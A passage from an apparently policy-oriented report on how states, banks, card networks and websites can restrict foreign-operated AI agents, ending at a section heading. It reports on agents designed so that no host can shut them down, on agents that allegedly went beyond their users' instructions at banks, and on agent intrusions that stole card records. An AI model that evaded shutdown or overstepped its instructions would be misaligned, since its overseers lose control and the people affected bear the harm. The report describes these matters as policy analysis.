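The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a general explanation for this kind of power in 2019, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Much of the world's business tends to end up passing through a few hubs, because customers join the networks that others already use and the largest providers can spread their costs over the most customers. A state can exploit a hub within its jurisdiction if it has the laws and agencies to give the hub orders. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

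Chavez's "long arm" and "kill switch" are the same two powers, applied to cloud services and AI. Under the US CLOUD Act, American courts can require an American company to hand over data stored abroad. Under sanctions and export-control laws, the US government can forbid the company to serve someone. When the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reports said he lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had chosen to disconnect him, but later corrected this after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose its service altogether.

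AI has hubs of this kind at several levels. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, three American companies lead the cloud market, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Few companies try to train leading models because it costs so much, and those that succeed can sell them worldwide from the same servers. The shopping agent's operator is within Singapore's jurisdiction, but the hubs it relies on are American.

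China can switch off services that Chinese companies run on their own servers, such as DeepSeek's chatbot, but not the copies of Chinese models that people abroad already hold, because many popular Chinese models are open-weight.

A state that uses a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to avoid that hub. Tan argues that Washington can use cloud controls only once, because China would respond by speeding up work on its own chips. Chavez expects each visible cutoff to lead some allies to replace American technology, and a few to turn to Chinese systems. But replacing a hub takes years, and Malaysia complied within two days of the rule's announcement.

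### What a country without big providers can do

Chile's police could report the gang's account to the model provider, which might close it for breaking the provider's rules against fraud. This needs no treaty and could be quick, but the company decides whether to act. It may find the evidence too weak, or it may not reply to a small country's police force.

Chile has more power over a company that does business there. Google, for example, has run a data centre near Santiago since 2015, and a judge could threaten its Chilean subsidiary with fines. Rules requiring providers to have a local presence would give Chile this power over more of them. A company might still resist an order to close the account of a customer in Singapore for something that is legal in Singapore.

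Going through the home state is slower and depends on that state's priorities. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that set reciprocal rules for cross-border data requests. These could help an investigator find out who runs an agent, but they don't cover closing accounts. Chile has no such agreement, so its requests have to go through the ordinary channels between governments.

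Some countries have bargained with Washington. The United Arab Emirates agreed to security terms for American chips, including audits and joint oversight, and American officials called their promise of continued supply "ironclad". Chavez points out that the promise is an assurance to a favoured buyer, not a law. It also covers only what the Emirates can buy and gives them no say over whom American companies serve.

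The European Union wants to depend less on foreign providers. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, from those that only have servers in the EU to those with a supply chain free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts that this will remove the danger of a cutoff, because a European cloud company may still rely on American chips, software and updates. American companies already sell "sovereign" clouds with local staff and encryption keys that the customer holds. These measures can slow a cutoff or make it more visible, but they can't override a sanctions order.

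Measures like these protect a country's own supply, but they would not stop a foreign agent from defrauding Chileans. To stop one, Chile needs the operator's provider to refuse service, and a Chilean cloud company can refuse only its own customers. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud oversight will work only if many countries adopt it, because AI work will otherwise move to places with looser rules. Chile would gain a lot from a shared scheme, but it has little leverage to persuade the countries that host the providers to join one.

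### Agents on decentralised and self-run machines

Some developers are trying to build agents that no host can shut down. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes the three technologies they combine. The agent's program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The computer is part of a network in which strangers rent out their machines for digital tokens. The agent pays them from a cryptocurrency wallet, whose key it keeps inside the sealed area.

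Hu and Rong's best-known example is Truth Terminal, which the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as a performance-art experiment. It attracted a following on social media and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a digital token that briefly had a market value of $1 billion. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue tokens to fund themselves and can create new agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the person who launches an agent there can't shut it down alone.

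These "sovereign" agents are less independent than the name suggests. A sealed chip stops its owner from changing the program but not from turning off the machine, so the agent survives a shutdown only if another machine can take over with the same keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make much of the sealed hardware, and users rely on the makers to vouch that it is genuine, so the agents still depend on a small group of mostly American companies. Truth Terminal also needed a social media account, which the platform could have closed.

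Both examples come from cryptocurrency speculation and are poor evidence that criminals or ordinary businesses use such systems on any scale. A fraudster can more easily rent a server under a false name, or buy a computer and run an open-weight model on it. Neither requires paying strangers in tokens or trusting a sealed chip.

Self-run agents are therefore a more immediate problem for a receiving state than sovereign ones. They are already in ordinary use, and no provider has an account to suspend. But the strongest models are available only through their developers' servers, and running thousands of copies at home takes expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. Many operators will therefore keep renting, and providers can still cut them off.

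Someone who uses an agent to book trips or collect stolen money also has to move money. They can use a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank's approval, but an airline in Santiago will usually want a card payment or a bank transfer.

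## Can payment systems stop a foreign-operated agent?

A government can try to block payments to the agent's operator, such as the monthly fee that the woman in Santiago pays the company in Singapore. It can also try to block the purchases the agent makes for her, such as her flight. If the fee is blocked, the operator earns nothing from her but may keep serving her for free. Blocking the purchases would make the agent useless for booking trips, even if the operator still got paid. There is good evidence on blocking fees, because governments and brand owners have spent two decades trying to cut off the income of foreign casinos and sellers of counterfeit goods. Purchases by agents are much newer, and a bank often can't tell them from the customer's own.

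### Who can refuse a card payment

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how a card payment works. The seller sends the card number and the price to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank sees which bank sent the request, the country, the amount and a four-digit code for the seller's type of business. It approves or declines the payment immediately, and the money moves later, often the next day.

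| | Monthly fee to the operator | Flight the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank, in Chile | Can decline the operator's charges | Sees an ordinary charge from the airline |
| Card network, in the United States | Can press the operator's bank to drop it | Can refuse agents that use the network's own scheme |
| Seller's bank | In Singapore, beyond Chile's reach | Probably in Chile, but sees only the airline's sales |
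| Seller | The operator itself | The airline, if it can recognise the agent |

Chile's bank regulator could order every Chilean bank to decline the operator's charges, much as a British court can order payment firms to withdraw from a website. But if the woman subscribed inside the app, Apple or Google probably collects the fee and her bank sees only that company's name, so Chile would have to deal with the app store.

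An operator with customers in fifty countries may not mind losing its Chilean subscribers, but it would mind losing its bank account, and the card networks can cause that. According to Krebs on Security (2012), their contracts forbid merchants to sell anything illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the network warns the merchant's bank, which must investigate. If the bank neither contests the complaint nor stops the sales, it faces rising fines. Chile could therefore use a private contract to enforce its law against a seller that no Chilean court can reach, provided the network agrees that the sale is illegal.

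### Spam and its three banks

Around 2010, sellers who advertised counterfeit pills, watches and software through spam email were as hard to reach as any agent operator. They had servers in many countries and replaced them at will. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, worked out which shops belonged to the same seller, and placed more than 100 orders. With help from the company that issued their cards, they identified the seller's bank for 76 purchases.

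Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that purchases from shops advertised in spam went through only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the shops advertised in over 95% of the spam. That figure is an estimate, because nobody could buy from every site. It assumes that all of a seller's shops used the same bank, which the purchases supported with two small exceptions.

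A seller who lost a web address could buy another for about a dollar, and could replace servers almost as easily. A new bank account took days or weeks, and Levchenko and colleagues found no payment company that would open one in under five days. Banks also held back part of a risky seller's income, commonly 10% for three to six months, and could keep it if they closed the account. Virus Bulletin warned that spam might not end if the three banks closed, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

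The researchers had not yet seen anyone try it on a large scale. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases and filing complaints. *Priceless* measured the results by placing orders with 40 sellers over two years. All but a handful of the accounts named in complaints were out of use within 30 days. The researchers then checked how each seller took its next payment and compared this with sellers whose accounts had gone out of use without a complaint.

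| Next successful order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| None | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks but hardly increased the number that stopped selling. Still, McCoy and colleagues estimate that a seller leaving a bank often lost more than $1 million in withheld income, plus the sales it missed while looking for another.

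Complaints did the most damage to sellers of counterfeit software. After 6 of 16 complaints, the seller had no further successful orders. These numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' forums also described one business after another closing. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to one software company that pursued every seller and then every new account, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. The campaign against online pharmacies was less consistent, and most pharmacies survived.

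The sellers that survived increasingly disguised their payments. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but by mid-2012 up to 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its charges through a Spanish car rental agency. Several pharmacies tried to screen out test buyers by telephoning new customers or demanding a scan of their driving licence, but this also drove away real customers. A spammer working for one of these pharmacies complained that only about a tenth of his orders were going through. According to McCoy (2016), the payment companies serving such sellers were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers by 2016.

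An agent operator that charges a monthly fee needs a bank as much as a pill seller did, and card networks can identify that bank by making one small purchase. But the spam trade depended on three banks only because nearly all the others refused it. The shopping agent's operator is an ordinary software company that thousands of banks would accept. It would become as vulnerable as the pill sellers only if the card networks classed it as a high-risk business, and a complaint from one country may not be enough for that.

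### The American law on gambling payments

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse payments to the few banks that served spammers, and noted that the United States already did something similar to online casinos. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for online bets that other American laws prohibit. Rules that took full effect in 2010 require card networks, banks and money transmitters to have procedures for identifying and blocking such payments. Card payments are fairly simple to identify and block because gambling has its own business code.

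Foreign operators responded to the law much as Swire's distinction between elephants and mice would suggest. PartyGaming, which was listed on the London Stock Exchange and earned most of its income from Americans, stopped taking their bets as soon as the president signed the law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed in the American market. In April 2011 federal prosecutors seized the two sites' web addresses and charged their founders with disguising players' deposits as payments to invented online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars settled the following year for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. In nearly five years, the payment rules alone had not removed the two companies from the American market, but they had forced them to use payment methods that prosecutors could charge as bank fraud.

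The Act also protects a bank from liability if it blocks a payment that it reasonably but wrongly believes to be illegal. Banks therefore have little reason to avoid blocking lawful payments. When New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many banks kept declining its residents' payments to licensed sites. A similar law on agents could lead banks to refuse lawful payments.

Payment companies can also cut someone off without a law or court order. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had found the site guilty. Iceland's Supreme Court later ordered a local payment company to resume processing. The British procedure, in which a judge weighs an order against the rights of users, is slower but would give an agent's operator and its customers a chance to object.

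### Recognising an agent at the checkout

All these measures targeted the seller. In the flight purchase, the seller is a Chilean airline that has done nothing wrong, and the agent's operator is not a party to the payment. Chile can block the agent's purchases without blocking the airline's other sales only if something in the payment shows that the agent made it.

Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 that could stop a foreign-operated agent, though they designed them to reassure shops and banks, not to enforce national laws. In outline, a purchase under such a scheme goes as follows.

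1. The network checks and registers the company that offers the agent.
2. The woman adds her card, and her bank confirms that it is hers.
3. The network gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. She can limit it, for instance to 400,000 pesos.
4. At the airline's website, the agent attaches a digital signature to its request. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the airline checks the signature against a directory of approved agents. The signature works only for that website and soon expires, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere.
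5. The agent pays with the token, and her bank can see that an agent made the purchase.

A card network could stop a registered agent everywhere by cancelling its tokens. A Chilean bank could refuse to approve tokens for that agent while leaving the woman's card working for everything else, which is far more precise than blocking web addresses. Chile could order its banks to refuse without asking the American or Singaporean government. If the networks resisted, Chile could threaten their access to new customers, as India did over card data.

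The weakness of these schemes is that they are voluntary. An agent can type the woman's ordinary card number into the airline's payment form, and the bank will see the same thing as if she had typed it herself. Many banks ask the customer to approve an online payment on her phone, and InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) describes how the checkout of Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, returns control to the buyer when a purchase needs such a check. That keeps an agent from spending money without its user's knowledge, but it doesn't stop a purchase that the user wants and approves.

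A government could require agents to use a registered scheme, and banks could insist on it by making customers liable for purchases made by agents outside it. Honest operators would mostly comply, because recognised agents are turned away less often. The register would also give the two American companies that keep it some control over which agents worldwide can make purchases. Registration identifies who is behind an agent but provides very little information about its behaviour.

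### Agents that log in with a password

An agent with access to a bank account doesn't need a card, because it can transfer the money itself. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let just any outside agent in. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that the bank refuses access when it detects an agent that has obtained a customer's login details. This could affect agents such as Meta's Muse, which went on sale in September with features for managing personal finances.

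An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, including empty the account, and the bank's records show only that the customer logged in. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called password sharing insecure and said customers could be liable for what an agent did with their login, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The bank prefers a connection that the customer authorises through a data-sharing company. The agent then never learns the password, and the bank can limit or close the connection. Some banks offer connections that let software see an account but not move money.

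JPMorgan also has commercial reasons for its stance on AI agents. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) links that stance to the bank's 2025 dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, which ended with Plaid paying for access. A bank that controls agents' access to accounts can charge for it and favour its own agents.

It is hard to judge how often the bank succeeds because nobody can count the agents it misses. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that unvetted agents were reaching accounts at American banks. EconoTimes adds that customers had given these agents their logins, and that some agents had phoned bank call centres and some appeared to have gone beyond their instructions. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems, although it had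 begun restricting outside ones.

Most of these agents are American, but a Chilean bank could use the same methods against a Singaporean one. The bank would have a stronger incentive than an airline, because it may have to cover the loss from a theft. A bank that can no longer detect an agent can still limit the damage by delaying large transfers or asking the customer to confirm each new recipient. The German broker Scalable Capital went further in August when it opened its platform to outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hong reports that users had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

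### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Anyone can hold stablecoins without a bank account, using a wallet, which is essentially a secret key. An AI agent that couldn't pass a bank's identity checks can therefore still store a key and sign payments.

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a system that lets an agent pay a website directly. The agent requests a page or some data, the site replies with a price and a wallet address, and the agent repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment. Coinbase said that December that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments, but a typical payment was worth cents or less, the total did not separate agents from other programs, and much of a surge that October came from people buying a speculative token. Agents were then probably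 a tiny part of the stablecoin market, which has over $300 billion in circulation.

A growing number of companies issue cards that let customers spend cryptocurrency over the Visa and Mastercard networks at shops that require card payment. These payments still pass through an issuing bank and a card network, though the issuer may be in a country with loose rules. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist, which found that some of these companies asked for no proof of identity and advertised that they didn't.

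Stablecoin issuers can also freeze their coins. The two largest, Tether and Circle, can block any wallet address from moving them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), by the tracing firm Chainalysis, reports that Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion, and argues that this can make stablecoins a poor choice for criminals. Even so, stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value, according to Fortune (2026). A freeze works only if someone identifies the wallet before the money has moved on and the issuer chooses to act. Chile can ask Tether for a freeze but has no obvious way to compel one.

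Bans on cryptocurrency companies can make payments harder to control. China has prohibited these companies for years, yet mainland users moved $104 billion in stablecoins directly between personal wallets, according to Chainalysis figures reported in International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026). These transfers involved no regulated company that could have checked the users or refused them.

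Some cryptocurrency software has no company that authorities can ask to block payments. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum network that mixes many people's coins so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Its developers had given up the ability to change or stop the main programs. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle froze coins held at the sanctioned addresses and GitHub took down the code, but the programs kept running.

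Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The court held that the law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, but that programs nobody can own, change or shut off are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges.

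The ruling concerned one American statute, which Congress could change. It still matters for the "sovereign" agents that some developers are trying to build, because a government may have no owner to sanction if no one controls the agent. The government could still act against the firms the agent relies on, as Circle's freeze showed, and against the people who built it.

### How Chinese relays get paid

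A relay service takes money from users in China and pays an American company for access to its models, so different governments can reach the two ends of the business. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (November 2026) looks mainly at the Chinese end. The firm surveyed 100 relays and found that they take ordinary money, including through WeChat and Alipay, and 40 also accept cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins.

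The other 60 relays apparently depend only on ordinary payments. The Chinese government could make it very hard for them to operate by giving orders to two Chinese companies. The figures don't show how much money moves in cryptocurrency, since a relay may accept it and receive very little. The headline of a Taiwanese report on yam News misreported the study's figure of 40% of relays as 40% of transactions.

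Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. This is consistent with a rush to try the model, though the firm says it can't confirm the cause from its data. Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency-tracing software to police forces, banks and exchanges, so it benefits if readers conclude that such payments are important and traceable. The payments pass through escrow services and other middlemen, yam News reports, but remain visible on a public ledger. Investigators can find a wallet more easily than its owner, but finding either one doesn't stop a payment.

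At the American end, a relay needs payment cards that the model provider will accept. Crypto-funded cards are a common choice, according to China Money Network. In September 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude 151 million times through 5,000 accounts to train its own models, and said that virtual cards had paid for some of the accounts. Alibaba had not responded. Stolen cards may pay for other accounts, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

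A model provider can refuse cards from a particular issuer, because the first digits of every card number identify the company that issued it. McCoy and colleagues found pill sellers doing this to keep out test buyers. Anthropic could turn away cards from companies that don't check their customers. It would also lose honest customers, since many people use these cards to avoid their own unstable currency.

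### Agents that need little money

Many agents are free to use, and their operators may be funded by investors, advertising, or commissions from the hotels and airlines they send customers to. Chile could order Chilean hotels to stop paying commission, and it could freeze any money an operator keeps in a Chilean bank, as Brazil's court did with Starlink's accounts. These measures would have little effect on an operator that is still spending investors' money to attract users. Payment controls could still apply to the woman's purchases, because even a free agent has to pay the airline with her card.

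A man in Valparaíso who runs an open-weight agent at home pays no operator. When the agent buys him a ticket, his bank sees a purchase by a resident. Nothing in the payment shows that software made it unless he registers the agent with a card network, which he has no reason to do.

Criminals depend on income more than most operators of foreign agents, and that income often comes from local bank accounts. If a foreign agent persuades a pensioner in Concepción to send her savings to a stranger, her bank can question the transfer, and the recipient's bank can freeze the money if it is still there. This gives Chile some power even over a fraud gang abroad. But the gang will try to move the money abroad or into cryptocurrency within minutes, so banks have to act before anyone has proved a crime, and they will sometimes delay honest payments.

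Issuing banks can also make stolen card records worthless by cancelling the cards, without needing to know who the thieves are or where they live. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

A hostile state can pay its agent's operators from its own budget, but it needs ways to pay suppliers abroad. Some states have built them. Russia launched a rouble-backed token in February 2025 that carried about $93 billion in transactions in less than a year, Fortune reports. According to Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026), states' use of cryptocurrency to evade sanctions grew 694% in 2025. Most of that money went on trade, and running an agent costs a trivial amount by comparison. An agent that breaks into a Chilean hospital's network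 to damage its computers doesn't need to make or receive any payments in Chile. One stolen card may cover whatever servers and accounts it needs.

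## Can local websites and identity checks turn away foreign agents?

An agent that attacks a Chilean hospital may not need to pay anyone in Chile, but it has to reach the hospital's computers. A shopping agent has to open an airline's website, and an agent that files tax returns has to log in to the tax office's system. The organisations that run these systems are in Chile, so the government can order them to turn agents away, and they can also choose to do so themselves. Either way, they must first tell agents from people. To refuse only certain foreign agents, they must also find out who operates each agent and from which country, which is much harder.

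### How a site recognises an agent

The simplest method relies on the agent to declare itself. A browser sends its name with every page request, in a line of text called a user-agent string. A site can also publish a file, robots.txt, listing which programs should stay out of which pages. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, most scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) still respect these files. But nobody verifies the name, and an agent can send the same string as an ordinary Chrome browser.

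The site also receives the visitor's IP address. If the address belongs to a cloud host, the visitor is probably a program, because few people browse from a data centre. The address also indicates a country, but only that of the last machine on the route. The Singaporean operator could rent a server in Santiago or buy access to a residential proxy, a service that passes traffic through other people's home connections. An agent that runs in the woman's own browser already uses her address.

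Signed requests are harder to fake. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at its own web address. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Visa's payment scheme for agents both use this technique. A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the private key, so a site can record an operator's conduct and bar it later. But anyone can buy a web address, so the signature doesn't prove the operator's legal name or country. An operator that expects a refusal can also leave its requests unsigned.

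Behaviour checks don't need the agent's cooperation. The site looks at how a visitor scrolls and moves the mouse, how fast it requests pages, and whether the browser shows traces of automation. It may also set a CAPTCHA puzzle. These checks worked well on simple bots. *The Agentic Web* notes that newer agents can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away, and that some people let an agent take over a browser where they are already logged in.

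| Method | What it proves about who runs the agent | What it proves about where |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Nothing, since anyone can copy a name | Nothing |
| IP address | Sometimes the cloud host or internet provider | Location of the last machine on the route |
| Signed request | That the holder of a certain key sent it | Nothing, unless someone has checked the operator |
| Behaviour check | Nothing, only that software is probably in control | Nothing |
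| Login | Which customer's account is in use | Nothing about the operator |

While agents are rare, even an accurate check can turn away more people than agents. The consultancy Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Suppose a Chilean shop's check recognises 95% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. Of every 100,000 attempted purchases, it would stop 380 of the 400 by agents and 996 of those by people, so nearly three quarters of the customers it turned away would be human. These error rates are invented, but any shop has a strong reason to keep its checks loose. Checks can also block agents that a site never meant to exclude. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that some sites mistake agents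 for scrapers.

Checking a customer's identity does not keep out foreign agents. Chileans log in to most government services with a single state password, ClaveÚnica. If a woman in Santiago gives hers to an agent, the tax office sees a Chilean taxpayer. She can also read the agent any code sent to her phone. A fingerprint check proves she was present at login, but the agent can then work in her browser. The check gives the tax office a person to hold responsible, but it doesn't show what software she uses or who runs it.

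### Who blocked agents in 2026

Amazon went furthest in turning agents away. In August 2025 it changed its robots.txt file to restrict programs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to exclude its store. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers saw a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that these details went into secure storage and Muse could use them without seeing them. In October Amazon also stopped Musk's Grok Bot agent from placing orders.

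Walmart, by contrast, announced on 21 October that it would admit outside agents. Each would have a separate profile under the customer's account, and the customer would decide how much it could spend (International Business Times, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026). Shopify had welcomed Muse a month earlier (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). CNBC found blocks or limits at eBay, the department store Kohl's and United Airlines, while Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out. In late November American Express warned customers that agents using their login details might no longer be able to connect, a policy much like JPMorgan's.

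These companies were mostly dealing with American agents, and no government had told them to act. Still, Amazon's treatment of Muse shows that a large site can turn away a well-known agent within days of deciding to. How the agent connects probably matters a great deal. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so its visits presumably come from data centres. Comet, a browser made by the American AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's own computer. Amazon tried technical blocks on Comet too, and ended up suing Perplexity.

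### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for a user who is logged in to Amazon. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

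On 9 March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, barring the Assistant from customers' accounts. The judge held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The appeals court therefore held that the user, with the help of a tool, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of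 the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent, and they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

The ruling decides only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. A company that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers contact the website directly, could still be liable. The appeals court left contract claims open, and a footnote quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Perplexity is no longer under an order to stay off Amazon's site, but Amazon doesn't have to give it access.

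Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners had lost control over the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter their sites (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its servers behave.

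The Singaporean shopping agent would have a weaker defence than Perplexity, because its program visits the airline directly from the operator's server. But winning such a case would help an airline in Santiago only if the airline could make the operator obey the ruling. A shop's contract with its customers is easier to enforce, since the shop can close the account of anyone who sends an agent. In 2026 Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, threatened to ban users who tried automated access. That approach puts the burden on customers, and Eric Goldman, an American law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, warns that people could face serious legal exposure simply for not checking whether each site allowed their visit.

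### China's agent-identity layer

China has designed a system that would let a website confirm that someone is accountable for an agent without learning who. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They work for organisations that helped build the system, and they report no results from use because they wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026.

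Suppose a shopkeeper in Chengdu wants an agent to order her stock.

1. She proves her identity once to the national online identity service, which the Ministry of Public Security runs. The service issues a code that stands for her in the agent system. Other services receive different codes, so they can't match their records.
2. Her agent creates a private key, which stays with the agent, and a public key. She registers the public key and accepts a digital credential that links the agent to her code. She does this for each new agent, though sub-agents that share its connection software inherit the link.
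3. The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages Chinese web addresses, gives the agent a readable name by which others can find it.
4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it signs the call and presents proof of its credential. The service checks both before it responds. Services may also choose to accept calls without this proof.
5. If the agent defrauds someone, investigators take the record of the call to the State Information Center, a government body that knows which code belongs to the agent. They then go to the ministry, which knows which person belongs to the code.

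Neither agency alone can identify the shopkeeper, an arrangement He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding". They acknowledge that only organisational rules keep the two halves apart, so a state that can give orders to both agencies can identify anyone. The person identified may also be a front for whoever really controls the agent. One advantage over the plain signatures that sites elsewhere use is that revoking a credential blocks the agent, from its next verified call, at every service that asks for the proof.

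Such an identity is much less useful abroad. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent orders wine from a Chilean vineyard and then refuses to pay. With access to the Chinese system's keys, the vineyard could confirm that the agent belonged to a verified person, but not who that person was. A Chilean judge cannot order two Chinese agencies to reveal the shopkeeper's name. Chile would have to ask the Chinese government, which could refuse.

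The system also offers little to the operator in Singapore, which presumably has no identity on file with the Chinese ministry. If it worked through a Chinese partner, investigators would reach the partner but might get no further. He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will fragment at the "rule-of-law boundary". A foreign government that doesn't trust a state's legal process has little reason to rely on a scheme that lets that state unmask users. By contrast, EU countries accept one another's official electronic identities for many public services because the same regulation binds them all.

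### Registering agents before they act

Governments could also make foreign agents accountable by requiring them to register locally. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose an independent legal registry that ties every agent to at least one identified legal person. They point out that today's technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their proposal, each registered agent would carry terms that software checks whenever the agent acts, and revoking those terms would end its authority. Governments would require agents to register before taking part in the economy, and organisations would admit only registered agents.

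Chile would require the operator in Singapore to name someone who answers for the shopping agent before the agent could book a flight. The airline would check the agent's signature against the register, which would supply the legal name that the signature lacks. Chile could also require the named person to live in the country or hold money there, which would make the register work as a local presence rule. Chile could then rely on the airline, the hotel and the bank to turn unregistered agents away, instead of having to threaten each company that ignored the rule, as Russia and Turkey did.

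Local websites and identity checks can turn away foreign agents only when they recognise them as agents. Registered agents are easy to recognise because they identify themselves. For everything else, sites still have to guess from mouse movements and IP addresses. If Chile fined a bank for every unregistered agent it let in, the bank would tighten its checks and lock out more of its human customers. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and testing it in practice as an open question.

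Registration also costs something in each country that requires it. Google could afford fifty registrations, but a three-person company might skip Chile, and the woman in Santiago would lose a service that had done her no harm.

### Blocking rivals

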